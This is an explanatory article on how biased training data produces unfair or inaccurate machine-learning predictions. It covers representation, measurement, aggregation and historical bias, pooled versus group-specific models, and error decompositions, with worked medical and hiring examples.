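# How bias in training data causes unfair and inaccurate predictions

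## What does it mean for training data to be biased?

In machine learning, a computer program works out a rule from examples, so a programmer doesn't have to write the rule by hand. The examples are called training data, and the finished rule is called a model. Banks use models to decide on loans, hospitals to spot disease, and courts to judge whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. In the broadest sense, training data are biased when something about them makes the model's predictions inaccurate, or unfair to some of the people affected. This definition covers several different faults, and fixing one may not fix another.

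Suresh and Guttag (2021) illustrate biased training data with two invented cases in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model on a hospital's past records to detect heart attacks, and it misses more of them in women than in men. The researcher suspects that the records include too few women who had heart attacks, so the researcher adds more such records and retrains the model, which then performs better for women. In the second, a colleague who is hiring laboratory technicians trains a model on résumés and human ratings of the candidates. The model predicts that women are suitable far less often than men. The colleague adds many more women's résumés, but this doesn't change the model's predictions.

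The first dataset included too few women. In the second, many women's ratings did not accurately reflect their qualifications, and adding more résumés did not fix this because they were rated the same way.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes a real case similar to the hiring example. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon built a tool to rate résumés for technical jobs and trained it on ten years of its own hiring data. The tool marked candidates down if their résumés contained the word "women's" or the names of two all-women's colleges. Removing the gendered terms did not help because other details in the résumés still indicated gender, and Amazon abandoned the tool.

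### How a model learns from examples

Each training example has two parts, features and a label. The features are the recorded facts the model may use, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and symptoms. The label is the recorded outcome the model should learn to predict, here whether the patient had a heart attack. The model is a formula that uses adjustable numbers to turn features into a score.

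Training goes roughly as Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, describe it. The program scores every example with its current numbers. A loss function then measures how far each score lies from the label, and the program takes the average over all $n$ examples:

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the features of example $i$, $y_i$ for its label, $f$ for the model and $L$ for the loss. The program adjusts the model's parameters to lower this average, and repeats until the average stops falling. Finally, someone picks a threshold, and scores above it count as a yes.

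Training looks for the model with the lowest average loss, which measures how far the model's scores are from the recorded labels, whether or not those labels are correct. If raters have unfairly marked women down, the model with the lowest loss will mark them down too. Each example also counts equally, so if women make up a tenth of the records, they get a tenth of the weight in the average. A model that fits men well and women badly can then still have the lowest average loss.

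Even if every label is correct, training data can be biased because an outcome is more or less common in it than in real life. With the usual loss functions, the best score for a given set of features is the share of training examples with those features that had the outcome. Duarte and colleagues warn that this share reflects how common the outcome is in the training set, which may differ from how common it is in real life. Suppose a pattern of symptoms is twice as frequent among heart-attack patients as among other patients. In a training set where half the patients had heart attacks, the best score for that pattern is 67%. In an emergency room where one patient in ten has a heart attack, the correct score is 18%.

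Developers guard against some errors by testing a model on data held back from training. In Suresh and Guttag's example of a loan model, 1,000 records are split into 600 for training, 100 for choosing between versions and 300 for a final test. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the "generalization gap" as the difference between a model's average loss on its training examples and its expected loss on new ones. A held-back test estimates that gap, but it does not help the colleague in the hiring case, because the model would pass a test on résumés rated by the same raters.

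### From a population to a dataset

Suresh and Guttag describe the creation of a dataset as a chain of functions. The chain starts with the true features $X$ and true outcome $Y$ that one would like to know for everyone in a population. A sampling function $s$ selects the people in the dataset. A measurement function $r$ turns their true features into recorded features $X'$, and a second measurement function $t$ turns the true outcome into a recorded label $Y'$. The ideal model would map $X$ to $Y$, but developers can only train one that maps $X'$ to $Y'$.

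Researchers use the term "construct" for what someone wants to know, and "proxy" for the recorded measure used in its place. For example, a credit score is a proxy for the construct of creditworthiness.

The heart-attack researcher fixed $s$. The colleague also worked on $s$, but the fault was in $t$, and each new résumé passed through the same $t$ before entering the dataset. So more data of the same kind cannot fix faulty measurement. Anyone who collects more records assumes, usually without saying so, that $r$ and $t$ are sound.

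Representation bias, or uneven sampling, occurs when a dataset has too few examples of some subgroup of the people the model will be applied to, or has examples that are not typical of that subgroup. Developers may have drawn on the wrong population. For example, data from Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or even Boston thirty years later. A subgroup may also be small. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, even a flawless sample of those adults gives a model little data on pregnancy. The sampling itself may also be skewed, as when records of an infection exist only for people who seemed ill enough to screen.

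Faulty measurement, or measurement bias, means that the features or labels record the construct differently for different groups. If one factory inspects its workers more often than another, its records will show more mistakes even if the work is equally good. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, diagnoses understate how many people in that group have it. Arrests are similarly a skewed proxy for crime where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily. These are all examples of label bias, because the fault is in the label. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of measurement bias in the features. Some credit records count only loans from formal banks, while immigrant communities have, at least historically, done more of their lending informally. In those records, a person who borrowed only informally and repaid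 every loan appears to have no repayment history.

Differences between subgroups cause errors later, when the program fits $f$. A single rule is suitable only if the same features point to the same outcome in everyone. Suresh and Guttag cite work on the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago, where phrases that would suggest aggression elsewhere were lines from a local rapper's songs. Fitting one rule to subgroups that differ in this way causes aggregation bias, which can occur even when nobody is missing from the data and every entry is correct. In an extreme form, Simpson's paradox, the trend in the pooled data is the opposite of the trend within the subgroups.

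### Correct data from an unequal world

Even if the sample and every measurement are perfect, a model can still do harm if the world it describes is unequal. This is called historical bias. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an image search for women chief executives in 2018, when women ran about 5% of Fortune 500 companies. The search returned few women. The results reflected reality, but better data cannot settle whether they should have.

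Suresh and Guttag's example is word embeddings. An embedding assigns each word a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a position in space, so that words used in similar contexts in a large body of text lie close together. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) measured whether the names of occupations lay nearer to words for women or to words for men in an embedding of Google News articles, and compared the result with women's share of each occupation in the United States. Occupations with a larger share of women tended to lean further toward words for women. The share accounted for about 46% of the variation in the lean ($r^2$ = 0.46), and occupations with an even split showed no measurable lean. In separate embeddings for the decades from 1910 to 1990, the lean tracked women's entry into those jobs.

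Garg and colleagues also had crowd workers' scores for how stereotypically male or female each occupation seemed. When they put these scores and the employment figures into one regression, the stereotype scores still predicted the embedding's gender associations, but the employment figures no longer did. The text recorded how people write about jobs more accurately than it recorded who does them. Whether this is historical bias or measurement bias depends on which of the two a researcher wants to measure.

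The type of bias in the Amazon tool is similarly ambiguous. Darapaneni and colleagues treat it as historical bias, since the data accurately recorded whom the company had hired. It can also be seen as measurement bias, because the data were a poor measure of who would have done the job well.

A current language model's output need not match either the world or the text it was trained on, so saying that a model reflects its data is at best a first approximation. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked OLMo 3, a model with published training data, to write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the workers' gender. The model's occupational stereotypes persisted through every stage of its later training, but it made the workers women more often than US labour statistics would suggest,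 except in the most heavily male jobs. The odds of a female character were about three times as high after the last of these stages as before the first, even though most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men in the first stage's training examples. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) reports that several models, tested across 41 occupations, instead produced too few women in male-dominated jobs and too many in female-dominated ones.

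Suresh and Guttag list seven sources of harm. Besides representation, measurement, aggregation and historical bias, they name learning bias (choices in training that widen performance gaps), evaluation bias (tests on unrepresentative data) and deployment bias (use for a purpose the model was not built for). Darapaneni and colleagues revise that list for newer systems. They leave out evaluation bias, give separate entries to biased labelling and to feedback from a model's own decisions, and add two sources. Retrieval bias arises when a system that looks up documents before answering favours well-documented groups and languages. Memory bias arises when a system stores a mistaken guess about a person and uses it in later interactions. Their heading refers to nine sources but their table lists ten, which suggests that the boundaries between categories are not firm.

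### Statistical bias and unfairness

In statistics, an estimation method is biased if its average result differs from the true value. Mitchell and colleagues point out that data, strictly speaking, cannot be biased in this sense, and they divide what people loosely call "biased data" into two kinds. Statistical bias is a mismatch between the sample and the world as it is, caused by sampling or measurement. Societal bias is an objectionable feature of the world that the data record correctly. They argue that perfectly measured crime data would have no statistical bias but would still have societal bias, since crime rates depend on social conditions and on what a society chooses to define as crime.

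Researchers do not keep these senses of bias apart. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, used a computer to analyze the abstracts of 6,520 articles and found that some research communities treat bias as a setting to tune, while others treat it as a form of discrimination. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that the dominant definition, a gap between an algorithm's result and the "truth", leaves out the harm that errors cause and the social conditions behind them.

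Researchers who study bias between groups use "biased model" in two senses. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 415 papers in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* and found that authors regularly confuse the two. In the first sense, a model is less accurate for one group, like a face recognition system that fails more often on women. In the second, its predictions depend on group membership, like a loan model that approves men more often. Li and colleagues suggest that the first is likely due to scarce training examples, and the second to a correlation in the training data between the group and the label.

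Inaccuracy and unfairness are different problems, and a model can have one without the other. A weather model that is equally wrong everywhere is inaccurate, but it treats nobody worse than anybody else. A hiring model can perfectly predict the ratings a prejudiced manager would give and still be unfair to the candidates.

### Measures of error and kinds of harm

Most arguments about fairness turn on a handful of rates. The table works them out for an imaginary heart-attack model and 400 imaginary patients.

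| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 200 |
| Had a heart attack (base rate) | 40 (20%) | 60 (30%) |
| Flagged by the model (selection rate) | 40 (20%) | 66 (33%) |
| Heart attacks missed (false negative rate) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Healthy patients flagged (false positive rate) | 12 of 160 (7.5%) | 12 of 140 (8.6%) |
| Correct predictions (accuracy) | 176 (88%) | 182 (91%) |

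The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. An error gap is a difference between groups in either rate. In this example, accuracy for women and men differs by only three points, but the model misses heart attacks in women three times as often as in men.

Calibration describes a model's scores before anyone applies a threshold. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30% of people with a score of 30% turn out to have it. It is calibrated within groups if this holds for each group separately. Even then, its error rates can differ widely between groups. Darapaneni and colleagues simulated 20,000 people in two groups, with base rates of 50% and 30% and scores that were calibrated by construction. At a threshold of 50%, the false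 positive rate was 26.7% in the first group and 9.3% in the second, while the false negative rate was 28.2% in the first and 52.6% in the second.

All of these measures except the selection rate compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so they are only as reliable as the labels. A hiring model that exactly reproduces the raters' verdicts has a false negative rate of zero for both women and men, even if those verdicts are biased. Mitchell and colleagues give this as one reason to compare selection rates, which need no label. However, a difference in selection rates may also reflect a real difference in the outcome, as it partly does in the table.

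Suresh and Guttag, following earlier work by Solon Barocas and others, divide the harm into two broad kinds. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a loan, a job or a hospital bed. Representational harm occurs when a system stigmatises or stereotypes a group, even if nobody loses anything measurable. For example, women are 48% of scientists in US labour data, but only 1% to 18% of the scientists pictured by the image generators tested in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), depending on the model. Both kinds of harm can have the same source, since an embedding that places "engineer" near words for men could both bias a translation and lower a woman's résumé in a ranking.

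### The general claim

Mehrabi and colleagues write in their survey that large datasets are often heterogeneous, meaning that they come from subgroups with their own characteristics and behaviour. This can bias the data, and "a model learned on biased data may lead to unfair and inaccurate predictions". They add that some kinds of bias can cause unfairness in different downstream tasks. A downstream task is a particular prediction problem with its own label, use population and decision.

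The claim that bias in training data causes unfair and inaccurate predictions is plausible but imprecise. Almost every population is mixed, so a mixed population is not a fault in itself, and we need to know when the mixture hurts a model. Unfairness and inaccuracy can also occur separately. If the harm varies with the task, then judging a dataset requires knowing what someone will predict from it and how they will use the prediction. The following sections test each of these points against the evidence.

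## Why can one model fitted to mixed groups be wrong for some of them?

Mehrabi and colleagues give an invented example in which researchers record how many calories of pasta people eat each day and their body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. A regression line through everyone's data slopes upward, so people who eat more pasta tend to have a higher BMI. But the sample mixes people who do not exercise, people with normal activity levels and athletes, and a line fitted to any one of these groups slopes downward. Dietary advice based on the pooled line would be the opposite of advice based on the group lines.

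Both trends are true of the same people. The pooled line rises because the groups that eat more pasta on average also have a higher average BMI. A regression on pasta alone combines two comparisons, one between people in the same group and one between groups.

This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, which also includes trends that disappear when data from different groups are combined. The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Overall, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but within departments, women did as well as men and sometimes slightly better. The overall gap arose because women had tended to apply to departments with low admission rates for both sexes.

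### How the mix of groups sets the slope

A line fitted by least squares has a slope equal to the covariance of the feature and the outcome, divided by the variance of the feature. Both quantities split into a part within groups and a part between groups. Let $W$ be the variance of pasta intake within groups and $B$ the variance between the group averages, weighted by group size. If every group has the same slope $b_w$, and the line through the group averages has slope $b_b$, then

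$$b_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{W\,b_w + B\,b_b}{W + B}$$

If $b_w = -1$, $b_b = +1$, $W = 1$ and $B = 3$, the pooled slope is $(-1 + 3)/4 = +0.5$, which has the wrong sign for every group.

Suppose the three groups are evenly spaced and equal in size, and the researchers repeat the study with the middle group making up seven-ninths of the sample instead of a third. The other two groups share the rest equally. Fewer people now lie far from the centre, so $B$ falls from 3 to 1 and the pooled slope falls to 0. Pasta now seems to have no relation to BMI, although nothing within any group has changed. Mehrabi and colleagues show the same effect with a second sample, where sampling one group more heavily makes the positive trend almost vanish.

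The change in the mix also makes the pooled line less accurate for the outer groups. It misses the average BMI of each outer group by about 1.1 units in the first sample and about 2.1 units in the second. Its average error for the middle group is zero in both samples.

Which slope is useful depends on the question. If all we know about a person is how much pasta they eat, the pooled line gives the best straight-line prediction of their BMI, as long as the mix of groups stays the same. But it ranks two athletes in the wrong order. Neither slope alone shows what would happen if someone ate more pasta, because people who eat a lot of it may differ in other ways too.

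Recording fitness level would solve the prediction problem here, because a model with a separate starting level for each group and one shared slope would then recover the correct slope of −1.

### When the relation itself differs between groups

The pasta groups share a slope, but in many populations the slope differs between groups too, and fitting one model to all of them then causes aggregation bias. Such a model may suit no group, or only the dominant one, according to *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the framework described above.

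Suppose two groups have the same average and variance for both the feature and the outcome, but the outcome rises with the feature in one group (slope +1) and falls with it in the other (slope −1). A line fitted to both groups together has the average of the two slopes, weighted by group size. If the groups are the same size, that slope is 0 and the line is useless for both. If the first group makes up 90% of the data, the slope is 0.8. The extra squared error for each group is proportional to the square of the difference between 0.8 and the group's own slope. That square is 0.04 for the majority and 3.24 for the minority, or 81 times as much.

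Every example counts equally in the average loss, so the larger group has more influence on the fit. Liu and Cui (2025), in *Data Heterogeneity Modeling for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, warn that models trained this way are prone to neglect minority groups. Making the groups equal in size would remove the majority's advantage, but a single line still could not fit two groups with different slopes.

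One example is HbA1c, which doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. It is the share of a person's haemoglobin that has glucose attached to it, and it indicates their glucose level over the past two to three months. Venkataraman, Kao and colleagues (2012), in *Ethnicity modifies the relation between fasting plasma glucose and HbA1c*, studied 3,895 people in Singapore without known diabetes. HbA1c rose more steeply with fasting glucose in Malay and Indian participants than in Chinese participants. Data from more patients in each group would give more precise estimates of these slopes but would not make them equal. Suresh and Guttag also use HbA1c as an example, and argue that a single model of diabetes complications is unlikely to be the best one for any group, even if the groups are equally represented in the training data.

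Records may also not show who belongs to the groups that matter. G6PD deficiency is an inherited enzyme disorder that shortens the life of red blood cells, which lowers HbA1c at any given glucose level. In *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent*, Martin, Samuel and colleagues (2025) estimate that about one in seven Black men in the UK carry a variant that causes it, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 White men. Fewer than one in 50 affected men have a diagnosis. Black and Asian male carriers had HbA1c readings about 0.9 percentage points lower than those of non-carriers, although their glucose levels were almost the same.

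Martin and colleagues then simulated two Black men aged 40 with identical clinical risk factors and entered them into QDiabetes, a risk calculator that many English doctors use. Before a blood test, each man's estimated risk of developing type 2 diabetes within ten years was 48.6%. Adding the average HbA1c of non-carriers who later developed diabetes raised the estimate to 71%, while adding the average for carriers who later developed it lowered the estimate to 30%. Real carriers were diagnosed about four years later than non-carriers, although this figure is based on few carriers and has a wide margin of error (0.6 to 7.7 years).

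Adding race to a model might not help these men. *Disparities in Glycemic Outcomes Persist in Youth with Type 1 Diabetes* cites several studies in which Black patients had higher HbA1c than White patients at similar average glucose. A model that discounted Black patients' HbA1c because of this difference would further lower the carriers' risk estimates, which are already too low.

The G6PD case is also an example of measurement bias, since HbA1c reflects glucose differently in carriers. The two categories overlap because a feature that is measured differently in one group usually has a different relation to the outcome in that group too.

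### One model or several

Developers have three basic options. For straight lines, with $g$ standing for a person's group, they look like this:

| Model | Formula | What can differ between groups | Data behind each slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | $y = a + bx$ | Nothing | Everyone's |
| One model with group as a feature | $y = a_g + bx$ | Starting level | Everyone's |
| Separate models | $y = a_g + b_g x$ | Starting level and slope | That group's only |

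The second option is enough for the pasta study but not for the HbA1c readings in Singapore. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example. One feature perfectly predicts the outcome in both groups, but a positive value means yes in the majority and no in the minority. The most accurate linear model that ignores group is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority. Even with group as a feature, no linear model can beat random guessing in both groups at once, because it gives the predictive feature the same weight in both.

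Dwork and colleagues define the "cost of coupling" as the largest gap in loss, over all possible populations, between the best single model of a given type and the best set of separate models of that type, one per group. They prove that this gap is at least 1/4 for linear regression, linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size, even when group is a feature. These are worst cases, and real groups may differ much less. Decision trees of unlimited size have no such gap, since they can branch on group first, then apply a different rule to each.

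In *To Split or Not to Split*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) compare separate models for each group with a single model that does not use group membership. They derive upper and lower bounds on the benefit of splitting, which identify conditions under which the group-blind model must perform worse. Hiding group membership therefore does not fix aggregation bias, as Suresh and Guttag also point out. However, the law may still require it. Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions forbid different rules for different demographic groups in tasks such as hiring.

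### When group information makes predictions worse

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows that adding group attributes to a model can improve its average accuracy while making its predictions worse for some of the groups.

In an invented example with 101 patients, all 25 young men and all 25 older women have a condition, and none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. A model without sex or age predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors. A linear model with sex and age as two separate features adds one amount to the score for being young and another for being female. The best such model predicts illness for everyone except older men. It makes only 24 errors, but it is wrong about every young woman, while the simpler model was right about all of them. Both amounts raise the score because young men and older women are ill, so the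 model also predicts illness for young women, who receive both.

The same thing happened with real sleep apnea data from 1,152 patients. Adding sex and age group to a model reduced its overall error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. Error for women under 30 fell from 38.1% to 26.8%, but it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this standard method on six clinical datasets. In four of them, at least one group had a statistically significant failure of what they call fair use, meaning that the group would have got more accurate predictions from a model without group attributes or by reporting a different group.

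They also tried separate models for each group. On a dataset of 25,366 patients, the separate models reduced overall test error by 3.2 percentage points compared with a model without group attributes, though error rose by 0.6 points in the worst-affected group. On another dataset, with 7,797 patients divided by HIV status and age, overall error fell by 0.4 points, but one group's error rose by 23 points. No method was best on every dataset, so they recommend training one extra model without group attributes and comparing the results for each group.

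A closer fit to the records may also be undesirable. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained models on emergency visits to a Boston hospital, with and without race as a feature. Accuracy was 76.8% either way. Adding race raised the average predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. The models were trained to predict the hospital's admission decisions, so if staff had admitted some groups less often than their medical need warranted, a model with race as a feature would learn that pattern more exactly.

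### How much data a separate model needs

Separate models can follow each group's pattern, but each learns from fewer people, so its estimates are less stable. Suriyakumar and colleagues derive a bound on how many people a group needs before a gain seen in training can be relied on in new cases. This number grows roughly with the inverse square of the gain, so confirming a gain half as large takes about four times as many people.

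Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise in which each group has its own model but borrows examples from the others at a reduced weight $\theta$. A weight of 1 gives the pooled model, and a weight of 0 gives fully separate ones. According to their error bound, a group should stop borrowing once its number of examples $n_k$ satisfies

$$n_k \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{2|C|}{\delta}$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of candidate models, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and $\Delta$ limits how much the groups can differ in which of two models is better, and by how much. With 1,000 candidates and a 5% chance of failure, a group needs about 2,100 examples of its own if $\Delta$ is 0.1, but only about 530 if $\Delta$ is 0.2. When groups differ more, a group needs fewer examples of its own before using other groups' data does more harm than good.

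They tested the method on 47 public datasets, using linear regression and treating an arbitrary two-valued feature as the group. It improved performance on many datasets and worsened it much less often. But on a number of datasets, separate models without borrowing did clearly worse than a single model that used group as a feature. Because the groups were arbitrary, the results are better evidence about the statistics of splitting data than about any particular social group.

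Recent medical comparisons of shared and separate models give mixed results. They use AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. *The influence of sex in diagnostic modelling of knee osteoarthritis* reports that using a separate model for each sex barely changed AUROC, which went from 0.764 to 0.767 for women and from 0.729 to 0.725 for men.

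*Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* reports much larger gains for a disease of the body's main artery. Its headline figures compare the best of five splits of the data, with AUROC rising from 0.838 to 0.946 for women and from 0.775 to 0.890 for men. Averaged over all five splits, the gains are smaller, from 0.80 to 0.87 for women and from 0.72 to 0.82 for men. The separate models ranked patients better, but they did not make more correct yes-or-no predictions for women, whose average accuracy fell from about 86% to 82%.

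### Are the subgroups real?

All of these methods need someone to choose the groups, and the obvious categories may not be the useful ones. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes a method that learns the groups from the data. With two models, the learned groups gave higher accuracy than a pooled model or a split on a single sensitive attribute.

Liu and Cui describe a related method for finding the division of a dataset that most improves prediction. On crop-yield data, it found two groups of locations that closely matched the areas growing rice and wheat, although the data did not include crop type. They conclude that when such groups exist, developers should either add features or use several models. Recording the crop would be simpler than inferring it, which favours adding features where possible. The same is true of fitness level in the pasta study and G6PD status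 in diabetes.

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) advises against both complete pooling and fitting a separate model for every unit. It favours partial pooling, which estimates a shared pattern and how each group differs from it. The less data a group has, the more its estimate is pulled toward the shared pattern. This makes estimates for small groups more stable, but it can also hide real differences between those groups and the shared pattern.

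They also warn against treating a discovered subgroup as a natural type. A clustering algorithm will divide even a uniform population into groups, and testing those groups for differences on the same data can make them look distinct. Data collection can also create apparent differences. In studies that use wearable devices, Bi and colleagues list measurement error, drifting sensors and periods when people take the device off as possible causes.

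Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, suggest searching for subgroups to find both people whom a model treats unfairly and biases in how the data were produced. Developers need to know which they have found before they fit a separate model for a subgroup. If one clinic's sensors read too low, its patients will appear to follow a different pattern. A separate model for that clinic might predict well until someone repairs the sensors, but would then be wrong for every patient there.

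## Why is a model less accurate for one group than for another?

Fitting one rule to groups with different patterns is only one reason a model may be less accurate for some people. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split each group's expected error into noise, misfit and variance. More training examples reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces misfit, and only new features can reduce noise.

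### Noise, misfit and variance

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days each patient will stay. Patients with identical records stay five days on average, but some leave after three and others after seven. Five days is the best prediction for all of them, even though it is wrong for many. Noise is the average squared error of this best possible prediction. It comes from information missing from the records, such as whether a patient has someone to help at home.

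Suppose the hospital could draw many training sets of the same size from the same population and train a model on each. If the models predict six days on average for these patients, the misfit is the squared difference between six and five, which is 1. Statisticians call this part of the error bias. The predictions also differ from model to model, and variance is their average squared difference from six.

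For everyone in group $a$, the expected squared error is the sum of the average noise $N_a$, misfit $M_a$ and variance $V_a$. The error gap between groups 0 and 1 is therefore

$$|E_0 - E_1| = \big|(N_0 - N_1) + (M_0 - M_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\big|$$

Here are some invented numbers for two groups of patients:

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
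| Variance | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Expected squared error | 5.5 | 9 | 3.5 |

Even unlimited data would remove only 1.5 of the gap of 3.5. The differences can also cancel out. If group A's misfit were 4.5, both groups would have an error of 9, and a more flexible model could create a gap between them.

Chen and colleagues prove that yes-or-no predictions have a similar decomposition, which covers overall error, false negatives and false positives, but the weights on noise and variance now depend on the model. Suppose 20% of patients with certain features die, so the best prediction is survival, and 70% of the models predict it. The variance is 0.3, the share of models that disagree with the majority. The noise is 0.2, and its weight is twice the share of models that give the best prediction, minus one, or 0.4. Expected error is then 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.38, or 38%. If most models predicted death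 instead, variance would be subtracted, because a model that disagreed with the majority would be giving the best prediction.

### Why each part can differ between groups

Misfit differs between groups when a model is flexible enough for one group's pattern but not for another's. A straight line can follow a curve closely only over a short range, so it may fit well where most of one group lies and predict poorly for people outside that range. The groups with opposite slopes in the previous section also had unequal misfit.

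Variance tends to be higher for groups with few examples, especially if the model is very flexible. But groups that share a model also share its estimation errors, and *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that the same error can reduce accuracy more for one group than for another because their features are distributed differently. For example, when a straight line is the right model and is fitted to data from 100 people, the variance of its prediction is ten times as high for someone three standard deviations from the average feature value as for someone at the average. Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, warn that guidelines on sample size for clinical models with continuous outcomes do not explicitly address the precision of predictions.

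Noise can differ between groups even if the same features predict the same risk in both. Suppose the best possible model is wrong about 5% of patients with clear symptoms and 40% of patients with vague ones. If 20% of men and 50% of women have vague symptoms, the model is wrong about 12% of men and 22.5% of women. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that in cases like this, the difference in features explains the whole difference in performance, which would disappear if we compared men and women with the same mix of symptoms.

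### Gaps that no model can close

Chen and colleagues also prove that if two groups have different noise, a model can have equal expected error for both only if it uses new features or has some misfit or variance. The best possible model has no misfit or variance, so its error gap is exactly the difference in noise. In the hospital example, the lowest achievable errors are 4 for group A and 6 for group B. Without new features, equal errors would require raising group A's error to at least 6, which would help nobody in group B.

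Real models are rarely the best possible, so developers can often reduce error for both groups before they face this choice. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*. A medical model may perform worse for a group than it could, or even the best possible model may perform worse for that group than for others.

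In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) estimate how much accuracy even the best model would lose under a fairness rule. They start from each person's probability of having the outcome. If that probability is 90%, the best prediction is yes, and it is wrong 10% of the time. Averaging these errors over everyone gives the lowest achievable error. If a rule requires the model to find an equal share of true cases in each group, the best model uses a different threshold for each group. Their method estimates those thresholds and the resulting error.

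The true probabilities are usually unknown. In a test on census income data, Sharma and colleagues estimated them with a logistic regression. The resulting estimate of the error limit was below the errors of all the fairness algorithms they compared it with, but it depends on the regression, which may itself fit the data poorly.

### How error falls with more data

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes as its training set grows. Chen and colleagues fit one to each group:

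$$E_a(n_a) = \alpha_a n_a^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of training examples from group $a$. The first term is the error that more data can remove, where $\alpha_a$ sets its size and $\beta_a$ sets how fast it falls. The floor $\delta_a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, due to noise and any misfit.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 for both groups, $\alpha$ is 1 for group A and 3 for group B, and the floors are 10% and 14%:

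| Examples from each group | Error, group A | Error, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 44% | 24 points |
| 2,500 | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
| 10,000 | 11% | 17% | 6 points |
| 1,000,000 | 10.1% | 14.3% | 4.2 points |
| Unlimited | 10% | 14% | 4 points |

As data is added, the gap in accuracy between the groups shrinks quickly at first, then levels off at four points. Each halving of the part of the gap above four points takes four times as much data.

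More data can also reverse a gap. If group B's floor were 8%, the two curves would cross at 10,000 examples from each group, and beyond that point the model would be less accurate for group A.

### Chen and colleagues' experiments

In 2018, Chen and colleagues applied this analysis to three datasets. The first was Adult, a set of US census records on 32,561 people. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict who earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, without using gender as a feature. The model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. It also wrongly predicted a high income for 3.3% of lower-earning women and 11.1% of lower-earning men.

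As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between the groups' false negative rates fell by about 40%. The fitted curves implied that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. The gap in false positive rates was already 7.8 points, so more data would probably not reduce it.

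Chen and colleagues then looked for people whose predictions might improve with better features. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. The researchers suggest that the available features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories might help.

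The second experiment predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston from the words in their clinical notes. White patients made up 71% of the data, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3%. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for patients recorded as "Other". The learning curves suggested that adding more patients would not help, so Chen and colleagues recommended adding features such as laboratory results and more detailed histories. Some of these estimates are based on few cases, since only about 86 Hispanic patients in the whole dataset died.

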